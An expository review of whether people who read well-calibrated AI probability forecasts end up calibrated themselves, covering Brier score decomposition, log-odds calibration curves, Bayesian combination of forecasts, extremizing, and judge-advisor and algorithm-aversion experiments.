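# Whether people end up calibrated after receiving well-calibrated AI forecasts

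## What does it mean for a user to be calibrated after reading a forecast?

AI systems now routinely estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a flight will be late, that a patient will return to hospital, or that a cell in a blood smear is cancerous. A forecaster, human or machine, is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance do happen. People who read a forecast usually form their own probability, which they then use to make decisions. They are calibrated if their probabilities match frequencies in the same way. A calibrated forecast doesn't guarantee that its readers will be calibrated, and few experiments have measured whether they are.

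Suppose an AI gives 80% to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen, so the AI is calibrated on these events. A reader who knows nothing about the events starts at 50% on each one, sees the AI's forecast, moves halfway toward it, and settles on 65%. The reader's forecasts are then 15 points too low. The reader had no reason to average the AI's forecast with 50%, because that starting point reflected no knowledge of the events.

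A person's initial belief is the probability they assign to an event before seeing the AI's forecast (for example, 50%), and their final belief is the probability they assign afterwards (65%). A user is calibrated after reading forecasts if their final beliefs match how often events happen. For example, events they put at 70% should happen 70% of the time. This test compares final beliefs with outcomes, not with the AI's forecasts. A user with private information, meaning evidence the AI lacks, may be right to reach a different probability from the AI's.

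### Scoring a reader

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the reader at 65%, the squared difference is 0.35², or 0.1225, for each event that happens and 0.65², or 0.4225, for each that doesn't. With 80 events that happen and 20 that don't, the average is 0.1825. A reader who adopts the AI's 80% scores 0.16. A third reader, who treats the forecast as near-proof and says 95%, scores 0.1825, the same as the reader at 65%.

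Brier proposed the score in 1950, and Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three terms, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. To get the split, sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. For group k, let pₖ be the stated probability, qₖ the share of its events that happened, and wₖ the group's share of all forecasts. Let ȳ be the base rate, the share of all events that happened. Then:

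Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum is reliability, which measures calibration error and equals 0 for a calibrated forecaster. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the events. Within a group, the average squared error is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ², which rearranges to (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The first piece is the calibration error, and the second, averaged over groups, equals uncertainty minus resolution. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the same three terms by conditioning on the forecast and applying the law of total variance.

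For the three readers above, reliability is (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 at 65%, 0 at 80%, and (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 at 95%. A reader who ignored the AI and stayed at 50% would have a reliability of 0.09. Because the error is squared, moving halfway from 50% to 80% removes three quarters of the calibration error.

Resolution is zero for every reader because each gave the same probability to every event. It can be above zero if we add a second batch of 100 events, to which the AI gives 20% and of which 20 happen. The base rate over all 200 events is then 50%, and uncertainty is 0.25. The half-mover gives 65% to events in the first batch and 35% to those in the second.

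| Reader's final beliefs | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 35% (moves halfway) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| 80% and 20% (adopts the forecast) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% (overshoots) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| 50% always (states the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row shows why calibration alone is a poor goal. Somebody who says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events do happen, but their forecast doesn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. Its score equals the uncertainty term, so a forecast beats it only when resolution exceeds reliability. The first three rows are more encouraging. The half-mover and the overshooter keep all of the AI's resolution, since they still give one number to the first batch and another to the second. An outsider who knew their habits could translate 65% back to 80%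 and lose nothing, but anyone who took the 65% at face value would be misled.

Two sets of beliefs can have the same reliability and resolution but be useful for different decisions. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example. One forecaster says 0% a sixth of the time, 100% a sixth of the time and 50% otherwise. Another says about 21% half the time and 79% the other half. Both are calibrated and have a resolution of 1/12, but the first is more useful to a doctor who treats at any probability above 25%, and the second to a doctor who treats only above 50%. This is a reason to keep the individual beliefs on file as well as the summary scores.

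### Which way the error runs

The half-mover and the overshooter have the same reliability score, 0.0225, although the half-mover needs to be bolder and the overshooter more careful. Telling them apart requires a different scale, log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% is 0, 65% is 0.62, 80% is 1.39 and 95% is 2.94, while 35%, 20% and 5% have the matching negative values. Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. Evidence that quadruples the odds always adds 1.39, whether it moves a person from 50% to 80% or from 80% to 94%.

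The linear-in-log-odds curve relates what a person says to what happens:

log-odds of the event = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

A calibrated person has a slope α of 1 and an intercept β of 0. A slope below 1 indicates over-extremity, which means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's knowledge warrants. The overshooter's slope is 1.39/2.94, or 0.47. A slope above 1 indicates the reverse, under-extremity, and the half-mover's slope is 1.39/0.62, or 2.24. In a study by Hegeman and colleagues, novices judging images of blood cells had slopes near 0.28 before they saw any AI output. At that slope, a judgment given a 95% probability is correct roughly 70% of the time.

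The intercept measures a different error, a systematic lean toward yes or no. A worrier who doubles the odds of every bad event would say 89% for the batch at 80% and 33% for the batch at 20%. Both numbers are too high, the slope is exactly 1, and the intercept is −0.69. Fitting both parameters takes forecasts at several levels, because the 80% batch alone would give a single point, and any number of lines pass through one point.

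The meaning of a slope depends on which probability is on which side of the equation, and papers differ on this. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits the curve to prices on prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and there too a slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme. An older model from psychology, described in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025), puts the person's probability on the left and the true one on the right. This changes the overshooter's slope from 0.47 to about 2.1, so a reader who missed the difference would draw the opposite conclusion.

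### Four things that are easy to confuse

The AI in the opening case is calibrated because its probabilities match how often the events happen. That stays true however readers use the forecasts. Calibration also depends on which events are counted. An AI that is calibrated over all flights can be badly miscalibrated on the forty difficult ones an experimenter picks out.

A user can be calibrated even if the AI is not. For example, an over-extreme AI might give a 95% chance to events that happen 80% of the time. A user who has watched it for months and lowers each 95% forecast to 80% is calibrated on those events.

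Calibration also differs from accuracy. The *Calibration* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, compares two people choosing between pairs of options. One is 60% confident in each choice and right 60% of the time, while the other is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second is overconfident but far more accurate. Common sense favors consulting the second person, who also has the better Brier score, 0.098 compared with 0.24 (lower is better).

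Reliance concerns what a user does with the AI's recommendation, and researchers define it inconsistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing views. If a user starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the oldest view counts this as over-reliance. A newer view covers only disagreements between user and AI, so it gives this case no label. Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

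That formula fails in the opening case. A user who has only the AI's 80% forecast should bet on all 100 events and will be wrong on 20 of them. The formula counts each of those errors as over-reliance, even though nothing the user could see distinguished those 20 events from the rest. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make the same point in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*: carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast is not a mistake just because the day stays dry.

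*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a better definition. It measures how often users follow the AI when its answer differs from their own. Reliance is appropriate when that rate equals the rate of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and maximizes expected payoff. The paper separately measures the loss from following the AI at the right rate but in the wrong cases.

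Under this definition, a user can rely appropriately and still be miscalibrated. Suppose a user starts at 40% on each of the 100 events for no good reason, then moves halfway to the AI's 80%. The user ends at 60%, and so switches from no to yes every time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, no policy available to this user does better, but the user's belief is still 20 points too low.

### What an experiment has to record

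To test whether users end up calibrated, researchers must record the initial belief, the forecast shown, the final belief and the outcome in every trial. They measure the users' calibration by comparing final beliefs with outcomes. Without the initial belief, they can't distinguish a reader who moved from 50% to 65% from one who began at 65% and ignored the AI. They also need the forecast to check that the AI was calibrated on the events in the experiment.

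Measuring one user's calibration also takes many trials. If a perfectly calibrated user says 80% about 20 events, chance alone will produce an average reliability of 0.16/20, or 0.008, which is more than a third of the half-mover's 0.0225. At 100 events, the noise falls to 0.0016. Hegeman and colleagues note that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more. Averaging over people doesn't solve this, because a group split equally between readers who end up at 65% and readers who end up at 95% has a mean final belief of 80%, which looks calibrated even though none of its members are.

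Payment also matters, and Hullman and colleagues recommend paying people for their stated beliefs under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, people do best by reporting what they believe. With the Brier score, where lower is better, anyone who believes p but reports q adds (p − q)² to their expected score. Hullman and colleagues also ask that participants get enough information for a rational person to work out the right answer. Of 39 studies that had found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants that much information in at least one condition. In the other 29, users who seem biased may have reasoned sensibly but had to guess how the task worked.

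*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) comes close to the full record. Its 377 participants each judged 160 photographs of faces, stating the probability that the person was over 21 both before and after a message from an AI, with a bonus set by a proper scoring rule. This produced 60,252 pairs of initial and final beliefs about people whose ages the experimenters knew. However, the AI's message was only "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", so it included no probability whose calibration could be checked. The paper also focuses on how far beliefs moved rather than how well they matched the ages.

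Most research on AI-assisted decisions records much less than this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that studies commonly treat reliance as accepting or rejecting the AI's output. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies collected decisions before and after the advice, which is the right structure, but the standard measures score those decisions as right or wrong. Sixteen of the studies reported plain accuracy.

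Yes-or-no answers cannot show whether users are calibrated. Suppose 80 of 100 events happen. Readers who think each event is 65%, 80% or 95% likely would all answer yes every time and be right 80 times. A choice shows only whether a belief is above or below some threshold. An experimenter could narrow down the belief by varying the stakes to move the threshold, but that is an indirect way of asking for a probability.

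Researchers can't safely infer people's probabilities from their choices by assuming that people say yes above 50%. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which participants, with help from a risk-assessment tool, gave both a probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule connected the two answers, and people did better on the probability task than on the yes-or-no one. This comparison was based on payoffs, so it doesn't show whether the tool's probabilities or the participants' were calibrated.

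## When should a rational user depart from a calibrated forecast?

A rational user with no private information should adopt a calibrated forecast exactly. Events that a calibrated AI forecasts at 80% happen 80% of the time, and a user who has only the forecast can't tell these events apart, so 80% is the best probability for each. In symbols, with A for the event and p for the forecast, calibration means that P(A | forecast = p) = p, so p is the probability the user should assign to A after seeing the forecast.

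The statistician Morris DeGroot, in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (1987), defined an expert as someone whose prediction you would adopt unchanged. Adopting it makes sense if the expert has all of your relevant information, and perhaps more, and handles it as you would with the right training.

To adopt a calibrated forecast, a rational user also has to know that the AI is calibrated. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, distinguish a forecaster whose record matches frequencies from one whose probabilities a particular listener would adopt. Suppose a new user who hasn't seen the AI's record thinks it equally likely that its 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time or 60% of the time. After an 80% forecast, their rational belief is 70%. If the AI is in fact calibrated, that belief is 10 points too low even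 though the user reasoned correctly. Human updating should therefore be judged against a rational user who knows the AI's record.

A rational user should depart from a calibrated forecast when they have evidence the AI lacks. Dawid and colleagues imagine an insurance broker whose tables show that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year. A model that takes only age as input would give every 42-year-old 11% and be calibrated. A broker who knows that this 42-year-old is a travelling salesman has a reason to move away from 11%, though working out how far is difficult.

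### Combining a forecast with independent evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. New evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. Suppose the user and the AI both start from the base rate and then each receive some evidence:

AI odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence

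own odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the user's evidence

If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence given the outcome means that, once you know whether the event happened, the AI's evidence is no guide to the user's. The final odds are then the base-rate odds times both ratios, which gives:

final odds = AI odds × own odds ÷ base-rate odds

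The rule divides by the base-rate odds because each forecast already includes the base rate, and multiplying the two forecasts' odds would otherwise count it twice. On the log-odds scale, the rule adds the two forecasts and subtracts the base rate.

Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved a similar rule for continuous quantities, in which you multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by your own and rescale. For a yes-or-no event, this rule is the formula above with a base rate of 50%. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a product formula for several experts whose opinions are independent given the outcome.

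Suppose the base rate is 50% and the user and the AI both forecast 80%. The combined odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 1 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 events, 500 happen. Each source gives 80% to 400 of the events that happen and to 100 of those that don't. Because the sources err independently, they both give 80% to 320 of the events that happen and to 20 of those that don't, and 320 out of 340 is 94%.

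If the base rate is instead 20% and both forecasts are 50%, the combined odds are 1 × 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, or a probability of 80%. The result is higher than either forecast because each source has found evidence that quadruples the odds. One quadrupling takes them from 1:4 to 1:1, and the second takes them to 4:1.

The effect is larger for rare events. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. A doctor who dismissed the disease because both estimates were 6.5% would be wrong about five times in six.

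### When the evidence overlaps

In the earlier example, the base rate was 50% and the user and the AI both forecast 80%. If they instead relied on the same features of the same X-ray, the user's forecast adds nothing to the AI's. Both give 80% to the same 500 events, of which 400 happen, so the right final belief is 80%. A user who multiplied the odds anyway would double count the evidence and reach 94%, which is 14 points too high.

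The forecasts alone don't show whether they rest on the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two people each see a flip come up heads. Each should put the probability of the two-headed coin at 2/3. The combined probability is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips. Clemen (1986), in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, objected for this reason to Morris's multiplicative rule, which doesn't let decision-makers express how far their own assessment depends on the expert's.

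Most real cases fall between the extremes. Dawid and colleagues work out a model in which the user's evidence and the AI's are both normally distributed given the outcome, with correlation ρ. If the two are equally strong, each forecast's log-odds get a weight of 1/(1 + ρ) instead of 1. With a 50% base rate and both forecasts at 80%, this gives:

| Correlation of the evidence, given the outcome | Right final belief |
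|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 83% |
| 1 (wholly shared) | 80% |

A user who knows only roughly how much the evidence overlaps can still get close to the right answer, because each step in the table changes the answer by three or four points.

Forecasts can depend on each other in stranger ways, at least in theory. DeGroot constructed two calibrated forecasters who only ever give 25% or 75%. Each is rather uninformative alone, but the event happens exactly when they agree, so anyone who hears both knows the outcome. When both give 25%, the event always happens, while the multiplication formula would put it at 6%. The example is contrived, and no sensible user would plan for it, but it proves that no formula can be right for every pair of calibrated forecasts.

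### Why an average is under-extreme

Many people who receive a second opinion split the difference. When the evidence is independent and both forecasts are 80%, that gives 80%, and 94% is correct. The shortfall is general. Let X and Y be two calibrated forecasts and M their average. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so a regression of outcomes on X has a slope of exactly 1. For the average:

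covariance of M with the outcome = (Var X + Var Y)/2

variance of M = (Var X + Var Y)/2 − Var(X − Y)/4

The slope is the first line divided by the second. It exceeds 1 unless the two forecasts are always equal, so outcomes vary more than the averages do. Averaging removes some of the justified variation in the forecasts. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that this is true of any non-trivial weighted average of calibrated forecasts, including forecasts of quantities such as GDP. Dawid and colleagues show that a weighted average with positive weights summing to 1 can be the right way to combine two experts' forecasts only if the experts always agree.

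Forecasters have long corrected for this by extremizing, which means moving the average closer to 0% or 100%, typically by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. The usual justification is that different forecasters have different information, an argument that the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* credits to Baron and colleagues (2014). In the normal model above, with a 50% base rate and two equally strong sources, the power should be 2/(1 + ρ), which means multiplying the average of the two log-odds by that factor. The power is 2 when the evidence is independent and 1, meaning no extremizing, when it is wholly shared.

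Satopää and colleagues extend the idea to groups of calibrated forecasters. The right amount of extremizing grows with the number of forecasters and the diversity of their information, and shrinks when they collaborate. Except in trivial cases, moving the combined forecast slightly toward the nearer extreme is more likely to improve it than to worsen it.

People often extremize in the wrong direction because they push the forecast away from 50% instead of away from the base rate. If the base rate is 20% and two independent forecasts are both 40%, squaring the odds of their average gives 31%. The correct forecast is 64%, because both sources found evidence that the event was more likely than usual.

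Extremizing also assumes that the original forecasts were calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that if the experts are overconfident and resemble one another, their average may be overconfident too, in which case extremizing would make the error worse. The forum post also raises the practical concern that the amount of extremizing is one more parameter for the analyst to choose.

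### Why good advice can't hurt a Bayesian

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of evidence more informative than another if, in any decision, someone using the first can achieve every expected loss achievable with the second. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives a readable proof that this is true exactly when you could recreate the second source by garbling the first, that is, by scrambling its results in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome.

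A user who has both their own evidence and an AI's forecast can ignore the forecast, so the two together are at least as informative as the user's evidence alone. A Bayesian will therefore do at least as well on average with the forecast as without it, provided they have correct beliefs about how the AI's forecasts relate to outcomes and to their own evidence.

Seeing another forecast can't worsen a rational user's expected Brier score either, because the expected score falls by the variance of the user's final belief, and a variance can't be negative. For example, a user at 80%, with a base rate of 50%, is about to see an independent forecast that will be either 80% or 20%. It will be 80% with probability 0.68, which would move the user to 94%. Otherwise it will be 20%, which would move them to 50%. The final belief averages 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, the same as the initial belief.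 Its variance is 0.042, so the expected Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.118.

This gives researchers a test for mistakes in updating. If people who see the AI's forecasts score worse on average than people who don't, by more than chance would explain, they have updated wrongly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to 227 radiologists, whose performance fell when the AI's predictions were in certain ranges. The test doesn't identify the mistake, and the paper leaves open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

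A user can pass the test and still be miscalibrated. Amin and colleagues show that, for losses such as the squared error, the gain from seeing the AI's output equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. For the Brier score, the penalty is the average squared distance between the user's final belief and the Bayesian one. The half-mover, who had no information of their own and stopped at 65%, could have gained 0.09 but loses 0.0225 to the penalty. Their score still improves by 0.0675, although their final beliefs are miscalibrated.

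### Is it safer to adopt every forecast?

A user can make mistakes at many points in this arithmetic, so a cautious one might adopt every forecast from a calibrated AI. Their final beliefs would then be exactly as calibrated as the AI's, but they would ignore their own knowledge. The following table shows the expected Brier scores for a calibrated user and a calibrated AI who each always forecast either 80% or 20%, on events with a 50% base rate.

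| How the user forms a final belief | Independent evidence | Wholly shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the AI's forecast | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Averages the two forecasts | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Multiplies the odds | 0.118 | 0.180 |

With independent evidence, the average is miscalibrated but still more accurate than adopting the AI's perfectly calibrated forecast. A user who cares about accuracy should accept a little calibration error for that much extra resolution. Multiplying the odds is riskier, but it beats adoption unless the user thinks there is more than a 68% chance that the evidence is wholly shared. Averaging looks like a sensible hedge here only because this user is as well informed as the AI. The half-mover, who started out knowing nothing, did worse by averaging than they would have by adopting the forecast.

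The loss from adopting the AI's forecast depends on the strength of the user's private information and on how close the forecast is to 0% or 100%. The loss is again the variance of the final belief the user could have reached. The next table gives it for private evidence that is independent of the AI's evidence and points the right way either 55% or 80% of the time.

| AI's forecast | Cost of ignoring a weak hunch (right 55% of the time) | Cost of ignoring strong evidence (right 80% of the time) |
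|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.042 |
| 99% | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

A user with a weak hunch loses almost no accuracy by adopting the forecast, but the loss is serious when the user has strong evidence and the AI's forecast is near 50%. If the user only has to make a yes-or-no choice, private information matters only when it could move their belief across the threshold for acting. For example, a weak hunch that moves an 80% forecast to 83% or 77% doesn't change the decision of someone whose threshold is 50%.

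Overlap between the user's evidence and the AI's also reduces the loss, and it can do so even when the two often disagree. In the model of Dawid and colleagues, if the AI's evidence is twice as strong as the user's and the correlation between them is 0.5, the right weight on the user's own belief is exactly zero. The user has only a noisier version of what the AI's forecast already reflects. So disagreeing with the AI is a weak reason for users to think they have something to add. A better reason is having facts the AI didn't receive. In the radiology study, the AI used only the X-ray, and radiologists did better when they also had the patient's clinical history.

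The best argument for adopting the AI's forecast is that the multiplication formula assumes the user's initial belief is well calibrated, which it may not be. Suppose a user is as over-extreme as the novices studied by Hegeman and colleagues, so that they are right only about 70% of the time when they say 95%. This user always gives 95% or 5%, has evidence independent of the AI's, and multiplies their odds by those of an AI that gives 80% or 20%. When the two disagree, the user ends up 83% confident of their own answer, which is right 37% of the time. Their expected Brier score is 0.227, far worse than the 0.16 they would get from adoption. If they first corrected their 95% to 70%, they would score 0.143. The same private information that would improve a well-calibrated user's score by 0.017 therefore worsens this user's by 0.067, so people who don't know their own record are usually better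 off adopting the forecast.

DeGroot pointed out that a user can also tell the expert system everything relevant they know. If the system can use the new facts and its revised forecasts are still calibrated, the user has no private information left and can adopt those forecasts without losing anything.

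## How far do people move toward an AI's estimate?

Most people who see another forecaster's estimate move part of the way toward it or don't move at all. Few adopt it outright, and even fewer combine it with their own estimate by multiplying odds. Psychologists were measuring this with human advisors by the 1990s, and researchers who study AI advice use the same experiment and scoring method.

### The judge-advisor experiment

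In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then repeated each question and showed the student's first answer next to a randomly drawn answer from an earlier student. The students gave a final answer and earned a small bonus whenever it was more accurate than average.

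The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, sees an advisor's estimate of 1830, and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advisor's estimate, which is a weight on the advice of 20/75, or 0.27. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The canal opened in 1869, so reaching the correct answer required a weight of 36/75, or 0.48.

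Yaniv's students also gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. They had no good reason to favor themselves so heavily, because the advisors were students like them and slightly more accurate, with an average error of 50 years compared with 56. The best weights, which Yaniv calculated for each question using the true dates, averaged 0.44.

The students moved too little toward the advice, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Most of their gain came from considering a second opinion at all. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice, and raising every weight they gave it by 0.17 would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, a difference that chance could explain.

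Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion egocentric discounting. They attribute it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. Consistent with this, Yaniv also found that the more knowledgeable half of his students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the less knowledgeable half gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, the weight that knowledgeable students gave advice fell from 0.33 when it was close to their own answer to 0.17 when it was far away. The less knowledgeable students showed no such decline.

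People also give weight to uninformative advice. In a third experiment, Yaniv's computer generated the advice by shifting the student's own answer a fixed number of years earlier or later, so the advice carried no information about the true date. The students still gave it a weight of about 0.3, and their accuracy barely changed. A low weight therefore doesn't mean that people are skeptical of the right advice.

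Many later studies have found the same pattern. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. No other feature of the people or the task independently predicted how far people moved on average.

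In these experiments, people mostly estimated quantities such as dates, prices and distances. If people treated probabilities the same way, a reader who started at 50% and moved 37% of the way toward a calibrated forecast of 80% would end up at 61%, 19 points too low.

### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

Two well-known papers from the 2010s seemed to disagree about whether people discount advice more when it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how real MBA students had ranked in their class, as did a statistical model. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles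 of the truth.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five such studies, some with different forecasting data or with another person's forecasts instead of the participant's own, and the model outperformed the humans in all of them. They argue that people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The model gave point predictions and participants made a single all-or-nothing choice, so the studies measured reliance and can't show whether anyone was calibrated.

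Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed all of them the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. People who believed an algorithm had produced the number moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from earlier participants. The preference for algorithms also appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to rely more on human advice.

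Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between a model and a human forecaster after some of them had watched the model make errors, while Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a person. Logg and colleagues note that in Dietvorst's 2015 studies, participants who had seen neither forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human. The preference for algorithmic advice that Logg and colleagues found weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among national security professionals who forecast for a living, who gave algorithms less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

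Even the people who appreciated the algorithm gave its estimate too little weight. That estimate, 163 pounds, was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so weighting every guess equally would have given a participant's own guess a weight of 1/416. Participants gave their own guess more than half the weight, though they didn't know how many guesses were behind the estimate. They also stated the probability that their guess was within 10 pounds, but each person judged only one photograph, which is too few to tell whether a given person's probabilities match how often they are right.

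Later reviews have dropped the idea of a general attitude toward machines. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Lu and co-authors, who tried to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch. Otherwise, they preferred humans by about half a standard deviation. The preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behavior. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that people underuse good systems in some circumstances and over-rely on bad ones in others.

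People may revise their probabilities similarly whether they are told that advice comes from a human or an AI. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), lay people stated a belief before and after receiving numerical advice that the experimenters attributed to either a human or an AI. Kovach and colleagues replotted the data and found similar updating under both labels. They treat this as suggestive, since their own experiment had no human advisor.

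### Why weight of advice fits probabilities badly

Researchers usually compare the weight of advice with 0.5, because averaging works best when two people are equally accurate and err independently. That benchmark doesn't apply to probabilities. The person in the opening example who moved halfway to the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.5 and ended up 15 percentage points too low.

A user with independent evidence should often move past the forecast. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the user starts at 60%, and the AI gives 80%. The combined odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or 86%. The user should therefore move 26 points when the gap to the forecast is 20, which is a weight of 1.3. Researchers commonly reset any weight above 1 to 1, as Logg and colleagues did, so this user would look the same as one who copied the forecast. If the user and the AI both say 80%, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined,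 although independent evidence should take the user to 94%. The measure therefore can't show how people respond when an AI agrees with them, which is when they respond least.

### An AI that only gives a verdict

The age-judgment experiment by Kovach and colleagues avoids this problem because it recorded people's beliefs both before and after each verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". The verdicts came from an age-estimation model published in 2018, which gave a probability for each face, but participants saw only which side of 50% it fell on. The paper reports the accuracy of their final beliefs but not their calibration.

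The participants had much to gain from the AI. Its verdict was right for 76.3% of the photographs, while their initial beliefs were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time. The median participant's initial Brier score was about 0.267, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Because half of the people pictured were over 21, this means the typical participant's calibration error was larger than their resolution, the Brier component that measures how well they told the faces apart.

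After seeing the AI's verdict, people moved toward it by 7 points on average. In 78.6% of cases their final belief was identical to their initial one, so the remaining moves averaged about 33 points. Of the participants, 8.5% never moved and another 80% moved in fewer than half of their rounds. Participants' accuracy rose to 66.2% after they saw the verdict, but 91% of them were still less accurate than the AI.

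How far people moved depended on whether the AI's verdict agreed with them. When someone was at least 90% sure that a person was over 21 and the AI agreed, the average change was less than one point. When the AI contradicted a belief that strong, people moved by 20 to 29 points. When it contradicted a mild belief, just across 50% from the verdict, they moved by about 8. Kovach and colleagues estimated that people who already put the probability that a person was over 21 above 62% didn't change their beliefs, on average, after an "over 21" verdict, and neither did those below 31% after an "under 21" verdict.

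Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for these moves. The AI gave an "over 21" verdict for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so that verdict should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75, and an "under 21" verdict should divide them by 4. The next table applies these ratios, assuming the participant's evidence and the AI's are independent.

| Initial belief that the person is over 21 | AI's verdict | Final belief by Bayes' rule | Participants' average final belief |
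|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 69% | About 53% |
| 70% | Over 21 | 87% | About 70% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

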